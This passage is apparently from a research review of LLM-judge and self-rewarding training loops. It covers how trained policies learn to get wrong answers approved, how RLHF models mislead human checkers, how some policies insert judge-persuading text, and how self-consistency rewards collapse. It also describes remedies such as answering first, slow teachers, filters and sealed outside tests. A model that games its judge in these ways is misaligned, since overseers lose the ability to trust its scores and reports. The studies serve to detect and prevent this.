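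Pan and colleagues suspected that the author and the judge were prone to the same shortcuts because they were the same model, but they never paired different models. Another of their results suggests that sharing a model can't be the whole explanation. A second copy of the judge, given each essay without the earlier drafts and feedback, gave scores close to the human ones. It had the same weights as the author, so the inflated scores must have depended on the conversation that the author and the first judge shared.

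### How much the shared base contributes

Zhou had other judges grade the Qwen3-4B policy's wrong answers from before and after training, to test whether the policy had only learned to exploit quirks of its own base model. If it had, judges built on other models would still have rejected its errors. The table gives the judges' false approval rates in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Rise in points | Share of rejections lost |
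|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (same model as the policy) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 | 17% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama | 43.8% | 55.2% | 11.4 | 20% |

Every judge, including those from other companies, accepted more wrong answers after training. The rise was 20 to 26 points for the Qwen judges, 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. The larger rise for Qwen could be an effect of common origin, but Gemma already accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training, so its rate could not rise by more than 24 points.

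The last column allows for this by dividing the fall in a judge's rejection rate by its starting rate. Gemma rejected 23.6% of wrong answers before training and 8.2% afterwards, a 65% fall, which is larger than for either of the bigger Qwen judges. The policy's own model had the largest fall, as one would expect if a shared base matters, but it is also the smallest judge in the table. Only Llama was clearly more resistant, but it became less useful because it also accepted fewer right answers. Its acceptance rate for right answers fell from 75% to 65%, and the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 27 points to 8.

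The panel accepted an answer only if all three of its judges did, yet it still passed 55% of the wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over the three runs. Training weakened the panel mainly because each judge accepted more wrong answers, not because the judges' errors became more alike. If their verdicts on wrong answers had been independent, the rates in the table imply that all three would have accepted about 24% of those answers before training and 47% afterwards. The overlap between their errors therefore added about 20 points to the panel's acceptance rate before training but only 8 afterwards.

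Zhou also proves that voting cannot help if all the judges score answers by the same signal of plausibility, because no ordinary voting rule can reject an answer that every judge rates as plausible. Whether real judges behave this way is an empirical question, and Llama's smaller rise suggests that they miss somewhat different errors.

When Llama, an unrelated model, was the judge in training, the Qwen policy still ended with a gap of about 40 points, compared with 61 points when it judged itself. Llama accepted fewer wrong answers from the start, however, so its strictness could explain the smaller gap. When the whole panel supplied the reward, the share of the policy's wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

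Wang's results are evidence against the shared base being the main cause. When the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained against judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the related Qwen judge lost 37% of its rejections, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo-2 judge 85%. The Qwen judge was also the best at telling the policy's right answers from its wrong ones before training. Across 12 pairs of judge and policy, judges that were better at this tended to lose fewer rejections (correlation −0.69).

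One of those pairs shared a base model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 96.5% of its rejections when judging a policy built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 97.5% when judging the smaller policy, which has a different base. Both figures are so close to 100% that a real difference might not show, but they don't indicate that sharing a base made the judge easier to fool.

Similar training also misleads human evaluators, who share no base model with the policy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check each output from a model before and after RLHF. On questions about long passages, the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one of the two reward models tested. On programming problems, it rose by 18 points. The model became barely more accurate on either task. The training reward came from automatic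 stand-ins for human judgment, so errors those stand-ins accepted also fooled people.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train one Llama policy and two Qwen policies on general requests, which have no answer key. The policies were trained against frozen Qwen3 judges, and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b served as an outside evaluator. When the judges scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually got the maximum score from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed, and using larger judges only delayed this.

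Judges that reasoned before scoring did not solve the problem, although the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose as well. The researchers read over 100 of the Llama policy's responses and found that they were unhelpful and contained text aimed at persuading a judge. GPT-4.1 also overrated the Llama policy's responses, preferring them to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a set of creative writing prompts. The Qwen policies never reached that level, so the most successful exploitation came from a judge and policy from different families.

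However, the judges were not fully independent of the outside evaluator. Liu, Yu and colleagues had trained the Qwen judges to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores. When they left the reasoning out of the judges' training, the policies scored highly only with their own judges. The Qwen judges may therefore have learned a weakness from gpt-oss-120b, even though the models come from different companies. This can't explain GPT-4.1's verdicts in the same way, because GPT-4.1 wasn't used in the training, and the failure was found only by reading the responses.

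### Which errors carry over to new questions

Zhou's test questions did not appear in training, so the policy must have learned something more general than a list of wrong answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) examined what carries over to new questions. In 814 training runs, they taught models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or to say "I don't know", which always earned half a point.

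When a judge rewarded a wrong fact, the policy mostly memorised it for that one question. Judges accepted wrong answers from their own policies 34 points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new questions. The form of an answer carried over much better. When the reward favoured long answers, the policy also gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. This fits the errors that Zhou and Wang found, since a policy can use a tidy or fluent presentation on any problem but a wrong treaty date on only one question.

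Wrongful rejections can spread as well. Yue and Vance made a Qwen judge stricter, so that it accepted only 35% of the original policy's answers. It then rejected 11 of the 12 right answers in the training data about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama 3.1 8B said "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer 94% of the time, so it had not forgotten the capitals.

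A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, because judges from different companies voted against the same answers. The judge–truth gap would not detect this problem, since it measures approval of answers and the policy has stopped giving those answers. Yue and Vance found that neither overall accuracy nor the overall rate of "I don't know" showed it.

### Making the judge answer first

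The judge in Zhou's loop could solve almost all of the problems on which it accepted wrong answers. Telling it to solve each problem itself and to reject answers when uncertain helped only a little, and it still approved 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

The judge's false approval rate fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accept only if the two matched. The judge could still see the policy's answer, and its own answer was right 97% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same instructions, accepted 3.5% of wrong answers. In a stricter version, Qwen3-4B solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

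A short argument explains why this works. Suppose the judge reaches its answer independently and is right with probability $s$ on the problems that the policy got wrong. It can accept a wrong answer only if it has produced the same wrong answer itself, and so only when it is mistaken. Therefore

$$f \le 1 - s$$

With $s$ at 0.93, a judge that works independently of the answer it is judging can have a false approval rate of at most 7%. The judge that was only told to solve the problem had a rate ten times that, so it cannot have been working independently.

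If the judge makes the same mistake as the policy whenever it is wrong, all of the 7% can still get through. Answering first limits the harm from a shared misconception to the judge's own error rate, so it is a weak safeguard when the judge is often wrong. A judge that solves 60% of problems could still accept up to 40% of wrong answers. In the coding experiment, answering first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points when Qwen3-8B chose among the 16 programs, but increased it from 59 to 64 points when the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B did.

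The drop to 1.2% probably overstates what the remedy would achieve in ordinary training. The policy made its mistakes without extended reasoning, so the judge could avoid most of them by solving the problems with extended reasoning. If the policy reasoned as long as the judge, a larger share of its remaining mistakes would probably be ones the judge also makes, as Lu, Teehan and colleagues' results on self-checking suggest.

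The extra reasoning may also account for part of the improvement. The judge in the original loop could write at most 256 tokens, whereas the model that solved problems independently in the Gemma experiments could write 2,048. Isolating the effect of answering first would require giving both judges the same token limit.

The method also works as a training reward. When Zhou replaced the judge's score with a match against the independent solution, the reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. With Gemma as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the independent solver, it accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers. The new reward stopped the policy from learning to mislead its judge, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat.

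Matching requires an answer that a program can compare, such as a number. Two good essays on the same question will not match, so the judge cannot test one by writing another. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric instead, but leaves this to future work. Liu, Yu and colleagues had already tried a similar method, in which gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each prompt in advance and a Qwen3-14B judge used it to score the responses. With the rubrics, the judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more often, but the policies still learned to exploit the judge. It did not write the rubrics itself or reason before scoring, so a stronger version of the idea might do better.

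## How the judge itself changes over rounds, and how an outside check detects it

A policy can learn to pass a judge whose weights never change. If the judge is updated during training, its standards can also slip from round to round. This judge drift can begin with ordinary retraining.

Suppose a judge scores essays as $aE + bP$, where $E$ is the number of claims backed by evidence, $P$ is the number of polished sentences, and $a$ and $b$ are learned weights that both start at 1. Over several rounds the policy settles on one kind of essay, with two supported claims and eight polished sentences, which scores 10. Developers then refit the judge on those essays. Weights of 1 and 1 still produce a score of 10, but so do weights of −3 and 2, so both pairs fit the new data equally well. A judge with the second pair penalises evidence, but this error shows up only on essays the policy has stopped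 writing. If the new labels also favour the policy's latest responses, the judge's scores will rise while its accuracy on other responses falls.

A rising acceptance rate does not by itself reveal drift, because the policy may simply have learned what the judge accepts. Zhou separated the two by having the original judge grade later responses, and the same comparison gives an exact split. Let $A_{j,k}$ be the share of responses from version $k$ of the policy that version $j$ of the judge accepts. Then

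$$A_{1,1} - A_{0,0} = (A_{0,1} - A_{0,0}) + (A_{1,1} - A_{0,1})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the policy's change under the old judge, and the second is the effect of the judge's change on the same responses. If acceptance rises from 60% to 85%, and the old judge accepts 75% of the new responses, 15 points come from the policy and 10 from the judge. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge's scores for an unchanged model rose from 4.1 to over 4.7, an effect of the judge's change. Finding out whether the newly accepted responses are wrong requires a held-out check, like the answer key in Zhou's experiment, because neither bracket measures correctness.

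### A system small enough to measure exactly

Nobody can test a language model judge on every possible response. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) avoids this problem by limiting responses to sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, which gives only $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible responses. Each response has a fixed true quality that the judge isn't given. The policy and the judge are separate small neural networks. Sarr first trained the judge to agree partly with the true quality, then trained the policy on the judge's scores while retraining the judge on the policy's outputs.

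The two networks have no common base model, so any failure must come from their interaction and the judge's original errors. Sarr could also calculate the policy's average true quality and the judge's agreement with the truth without sampling. Sarr measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge orders the sequences correctly and 0 if its order is unrelated to the correct one.

In the baseline, quality rose sharply in the first round and then almost stopped improving. The policy's outputs quickly became less varied, and by the third round the policy was writing nearly the same sequence every time. The judge's agreement with the truth fell, most steeply at the start, but the average score it gave the policy kept rising to the end.

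| How the judge changed | Final true quality | Final agreement with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Updated as often as the policy (baseline) | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average of several live judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Reset periodically toward its starting state | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Updated once for every 10 policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Updated once for every 10, with some true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
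| Corrected toward the truth throughout | 2.21 | 0.99 |

Freezing the judge prevented drift but hardly improved the policy, since a frozen judge keeps its original errors. Updating it a tenth as often worked much better. Sarr attributes this to the policy having more time to explore before its outputs narrow and the judge starts learning from the narrowed set. Correcting the judge with the true quality worked best, though developers of real systems don't have that for most tasks. This result does show that the policy could have learned more than it did in the baseline.

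The benefit of slower updates is probably smaller than the table suggests. Sarr tried updating the judge once every two, five and ten policy updates and reported the best of the three. The baseline mean of 1.59 was also lowered by one of its five runs, which settled on much worse sequences than the others. Averaging several judges eliminated that bad run without improving the good ones, and this raised the mean to 1.75. About half of the improvement from 1.59 to 1.91 may therefore come from avoiding bad runs.

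Adding true labels for a small random sample of sequences raised quality a little further, to 1.98. The sample covers sequences the policy no longer generates, where a drifting judge loses accuracy. URPO's preference data and Math-Verify's labels in Cooper have a similar role in language models, although Cooper's labels are for the policy's latest responses.

### Rewards for agreeing with oneself

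The clearest evidence from language models comes from training that rewards a model's answers for agreeing with each other. The policy writes several answers to a question, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. The majority vote is the judge, and because all the answers come from the current policy, every update to the policy also changes the judge.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse a simple version in which an answer's reward is the probability that another sample will match it. If answer $i$ has probability $p_i$, idealised training on a single question changes that probability at the rate

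$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(p_i - S), \qquad S = \sum_j p_j^2$$

where $S$ is also the average reward. An answer becomes more likely only if its probability is above $S$. With the probabilities from the treaty-date example (50% for a wrong answer, 30% for the right one and 20% for another wrong one), $S$ is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38, so again only the first answer grows. If training continues, the average reward approaches 1 and accuracy on this question approaches zero.

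The same process should help on questions where the majority is right, and at first it does. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes over 32 answers to each problem. With two of their three training sets, accuracy on held-out competition problems roughly doubled, about as much as when they trained on the true answers.

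The third training set was DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,400 problems. Accuracy again rose quickly, but it peaked between about step 400 and step 600 and then collapsed. At 16 problems per step, this happened before the model had seen every problem once. After the collapse, it wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This is easier to learn than mathematics, and it earns the full reward because the votes always agree, so training does not correct it.

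*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tracked how often the majority answer was correct during this kind of training. That accuracy rose briefly, then fell to nearly zero within a few hundred steps. In one example, the trained model correctly worked out that 109 + 33 = 142 but gave 0 as its final answer. The vote compares only final answers, so the model had changed the part that the reward depends on and left the reasoning intact.

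The same pattern appears with rewards other than voting. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards that a model can calculate from its own outputs, including direct measures of its confidence. Performance rose and then fell with all of them. The timing of the fall depended mainly on the starting model, not on engineering choices. He, Zuo and colleagues suggest using this timing to predict how much a model would gain from training on true answers.

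Shafayat and colleagues also found that small training sets avoid the collapse. When they trained on the 30 problems of a single exam, the model settled on one answer to each problem and the reward levelled off, but accuracy did not collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation. An update that makes an answer more likely on one problem can also make it more likely on others, and with enough problems these side effects can push the model toward giving the same answer to every problem. In the paper's experiments, collapse became more common as the number of problems grew. Strengthening the side effects made it even more common, and nearly every run collapsed once an update affected other problems as strongly as its own.

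### What delayed or prevented the collapse

One remedy is to use votes from a model other than the current policy. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once, before training, and used those labels throughout. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as when the current policy voted. The fixed labels contained the original model's mistakes, but they could not get worse as the policy changed.

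Zhang and colleagues let the labels improve slowly instead. A second copy of the model, the teacher, does the voting, and after each step its weights move slightly toward the policy's:

$$\text{teacher} \leftarrow \alpha \cdot \text{teacher} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{policy}$$

During training $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, so the teacher's step toward the policy shrinks from 1% of the way to 0.01%. Its labels became steadily more accurate and training did not collapse. With a frozen teacher, label accuracy stayed nearly flat and the trained models were mostly weaker. For example, Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO scored 94.0% on GSM8K with the slow teacher and 88.4% with the frozen one. In the toy experiment, too, a slowly changing judge did better than a fast or frozen one. However, a slow teacher still follows the policy, so it might develop the same errors in a much longer run.

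Training that avoids collapse can still produce a weaker model than training on true answers. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the model trained with the slow teacher scored 16.4%, while one trained on true answers scored 24.6%.

Zhang and colleagues' ICLR 2026 paper presents the slow teacher alongside another version of Co-rewarding, which keeps the current policy as the voter but asks each question in two wordings. The majority answer to one wording becomes the label for the other. This prevented collapse on the MATH training set but not on DAPO. A model that gives the same answer to every question also passes this check, because rewording a question does not change the model's answer.

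On DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues also postponed the collapse beyond three passes over the data by training on the easiest third of the problems, even when they chose those problems by how strongly the model's votes agreed. Stopping early also worked, using true answers for 1% of the problems, or about 170. This small sample was enough to choose when to stop because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets.

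Developers can also reward variety. Hwang and Hwang analysed the effect of pushing a policy toward giving all $n$ possible answers equal probability. In their idealised model, collapse is almost certain if the push is weaker than $1/n$ and impossible if it is stronger than $n/(4(n-1))$. With 10 possible answers, these limits are 0.1 and about 0.28. Between the limits, the outcome depends on how concentrated the policy already is, so a weaker push can be enough if it starts early. Because the push treats all answers alike, it preserves their order and can't make a right answer more likely than a wrong one that the policy already favours. In their experiments on MATH500, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 answers was right, but the average single answer was less accurate than without the bonus.

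### Filtering the questions

In self-play, a model writes its own problems as well as solving them, so drift can also arise through the problems it writes. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles. As proposer, it wrote short Python programs with inputs, and as solver, it predicted what each program would print. A filter ran every program twice and admitted it only if it worked and printed the same thing both times. The solver was rewarded either for matching the true output or by the share of its 16 answers that agreed with one another.

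The table gives accuracy on held-out problems, including a second version of the task in a made-up language where every valid program has exactly one output. In each row, the proposer's and solver's rewards use the same kind of information.

| Solver's reward | Python, with filter | Python, no filter | Made-up language, with filter | Made-up language, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
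| Agreement | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |

Before training, the model scored about 14% on the Python task and 53% in the made-up language. Without the filter, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy reached nearly 100 points within about 200 steps. With the filter, agreement worked almost as well as the true outputs. The filter never gives the solver an answer, but it adds outside information because the Python interpreter determines which problems have a definite answer.

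The reward based on true outputs also failed on the Python task without the filter, because the proposer began writing programs that print something different each time. It did not collapse in the made-up language, where such programs are impossible. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward is sufficient without a filter, but their comparison supports this only for tasks where the model can write questions with no fixed answer. It is less clear why the agreement reward collapses. They argue that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems, but they also found that the collapse was faster when the proposer had access to true outputs. They attribute this to the proposer's cleaner problems, which conflicts with their first explanation.

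The gap between agreement and accuracy on the training problems gave early warning when the filter let bad programs through. When the filter admitted 5% of the programs it should have rejected, this gap rose from 16 to 44 points, while held-out accuracy stayed at 67%. Held-out accuracy was still 65% when the filter admitted 20% of them, but fell to 0.4% at 40%. A developer watching only an average over several kinds of task would have missed that failure, because the average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%.

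In another run, Pu and colleagues used the strict filter for 150 steps before letting 5% through. By step 450, accuracy was 42%, compared with 67% for the run that stayed strict. They take this as evidence that even a late leak does harm. But the run with a 5% leak from the start also ended at about 67%, so the difference may be partly chance.

### Evidence hidden from the loop

These experiments used their labelled samples mostly to detect a collapse or decide when to stop training. An outside check can also decide, after every round, whether the new policy replaces the old one. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) built such a check, called SealedLoop, for robots and self-driving vehicles. The training process can't access or influence the outside judge, its test cases or its schedule, and its only feedback is whether each new policy was kept.

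In the robot task, a simulated arm puts a grocery item in a basket. The loop's own judge is a classifier that labels each attempt a success or failure from its last camera images. The policy trains on the attempts the judge classifies as successes, and the judge then retrains on its own labels. The hidden judge is the simulator's record of whether the object reached the basket. In the driving task, the loop trains on recordings from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and its judge is a network that predicts a driving score between 0 and 1. The hidden judge is the true score on recordings from Boston.

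A loop can report a false gain for two reasons. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the improvement that the loop's judge reports, $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ the true improvement on the loop's own test cases, and $\Delta$ the true improvement on the hidden ones. Then

$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \underbrace{(\hat\Delta - \Delta_{\text{in}})}_{\text{judge error}} + \underbrace{(\Delta_{\text{in}} - \Delta)}_{\text{transfer gap}}$$

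Suppose the judge's scores rise by 10 points, while true scores rise by 6 on the loop's cases and fall by 2 on the hidden cases. The judge error is then 4 points and the transfer gap is 8. A better judge can reduce only the judge error. In one set of driving runs, the policies' true scores rose by about 0.05 on the loop's own test scenes but fell by 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston. Even with the true scores on the loop's own scenes, the acceptance test would have kept 8 of the 15 new policies, all of which were worse in Boston. The unfamiliar city explains only part of the decline, because the policies also got worse on new recordings from the training cities.

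### The sequential test

The hidden judge compares the old and new policies on the same test cases, one at a time. The score difference on case $i$, $d_i$, is between −1 and 1. After each case, the test updates an interval for the average gain. It accepts the new policy if the whole interval is above zero, rejects it if the whole interval is below zero, and otherwise runs another case. If it reaches its limit without a decision, it keeps the old policy.

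An ordinary confidence interval does not allow this, because checking it repeatedly and stopping at the first good result gives chance more opportunities to produce one. SealedLoop's interval comes from a betting argument instead. To test whether the average gain could be $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that each difference will come out above $m$. After $t$ cases the capital is

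$$K_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1 + \lambda_i\,(d_i - m)\big)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier cases only and small enough that the capital stays positive. If $m$ is the true average gain, the bets are fair, and a result known as Ville's inequality limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, the test rules out $m$. Take $m = 0$ and a constant $\lambda$ of 0.5. A case where only the new policy succeeds multiplies the capital by 1.5, and one where only the old policy succeeds halves it. Eight successes of the first kind in a row would bring it to about 25.6. The full test averages this gambler's capital with that of a second one who bets in the other direction, and it reads at least 10 cases before deciding.

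The bets are fair only if the test cases are independent of the policy. An improver that had seen the cases could fit the policy to them, and the test would then show a gain that doesn't hold on other cases. Huang and colleagues therefore fixed the cases before each round of training and hid the files. Under these conditions, a policy that is no better than the old one has at most a 5% chance of being kept in each round. On 76 pairs of driving policies with known differences, the test accepted 11 of the 12 real gains and none of the 59 losses.

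### How the robot's judge went wrong

In one round, the robot policy failed 196 times on the test cases, and the loop's classifier accepted 65 of those failures as successes. In the failures Huang and colleagues illustrate, the gripper was still holding the can at the edge of the basket, so the last images looked almost the same as a success. The classifier from before the first round gave two of these failures scores of 0.96 and 0.95, so the new policy had exposed a weakness that was there from the beginning rather than one caused by drift.

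The classifier did drift in another run. In one round, the policy succeeded at every attempt collected for training, so the classifier was retrained on successes alone. The next policy failed 36 times, and the retrained classifier accepted all 36 failures, while the original accepted none. As in the essay example, the retrained classifier had no data on the cases it got wrong. Keeping some old failures in its training data might have prevented this, but the experiment did not test it.

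Such failures were rare and did little harm. When Huang and colleagues repeated the classifier's 114 decisions with the original version, only 7 changed, and no run would have kept a different policy. The retrained classifier was often undecided where the original would have rejected a policy, but the old policy stays in place either way.

The source of the judge's labels mattered more in driving. When the judge retrained on its own preferences, it overstated the first new policy's gain on the loop's own scenes by 0.070, and in each of three runs it kept a policy that was worse in Boston. A judge retrained on true scores kept no such policy. Later in training, both kinds of judge became too pessimistic. Drift can therefore make a loop reject real improvements as well as accept false ones. In a separate experiment where the policy was improving, the learned judge accepted only one of 11 gains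 that the hidden test accepted.

Ready-made judges from outside the loop solved only part of the problem. Four vision-language models and a robot reward model all rejected the 36 failures that the retrained classifier had accepted. But on the 196 failures that included the near-misses, three of the five accepted more than the classifier did. The largest model accepted only 3% of these failures, but it also accepted only 69% of the true successes across all the recorded attempts.

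### The price of an outside check

The outside evaluation took more testing than the loop's own. The classifier's test used up to 300 pairs of robot attempts per round, while the hidden test could use up to 1,000. The hidden test used a median of 191, but it used all 1,000 in 32 of 114 rounds. In the main driving runs, it used about 355,000 frames, 47% of the number needed to score the whole hidden set every round.

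A fixed sample can require less reading than a sequential test. On the driving pairs with known differences, reading 50 recordings once found an average of 10.8 of the 12 real gains using 22% of the frames, while the sequential test found 11.2 using 53%. The extra reading gives the sequential test an error rate that holds whenever it stops. Small gains take a lot of reading to detect under any rule, and the robot tests that remained undecided would have needed a median of 4.7 times their budget.

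Policies chosen by the hidden test were not clearly better than those chosen by the classifier. On familiar starting positions with new random conditions, the final policies improved by 18 points with the hidden test and 21 with the classifier. On new starting positions, they improved by 6 points with the hidden test and 2 with the classifier. Using true success to judge the same 300 pairs as the classifier gave the same decision as the hidden test in 44 of 45 rounds, so for this task accurate labels mattered more than extra tests.

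### What carries over to language models

The sequential test needs only a score for each policy on the same case, so it applies directly to language models on tasks with checkable answers. Developers could give the old and new policies the same hidden mathematics problems and have a program mark them, which would be much cheaper than testing robots. The distinction between judge error and transfer gap also applies to language models. Developers can measure judge error by checking the judge's verdicts on the loop's own prompts, and the transfer gap by checking the policy on unfamiliar prompts.

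Essays and advice are harder because no simulator can record whether they succeeded. The hidden judge would have to be a group of people or another model, and the 5% guarantee would then cover that judge's scores, not true quality. Huang and colleagues replaced the simulator's record with a vision-language model, which accepted 24% of failures and rejected 18% of successes. If the hidden judge is a language model, it may also share errors with the policy. Hossain and colleagues found this even for judges from different companies. Sealing the hidden judge prevents the policy from training against it, but can't remove misconceptions the two shared before the first round.

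Hidden questions also become less useful with reuse. In driving, every round used the same Boston recordings, so each decision revealed a little about them. Five rounds reveal very little, but a language model loop with hundreds of rounds would need fresh questions. Those questions must not already be in the base model's training data. Robot experiments can generate new starting positions whenever they are needed.

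The robot and driving results are weak evidence of how often language model judges drift, because the judges in those loops were small networks trained for one task, not policies grading themselves. The test also controls only which policies are kept, not what training rewards. When the hidden judge made that choice, the first set of driving loops rejected all 15 new policies and ended with the policy they had started from.
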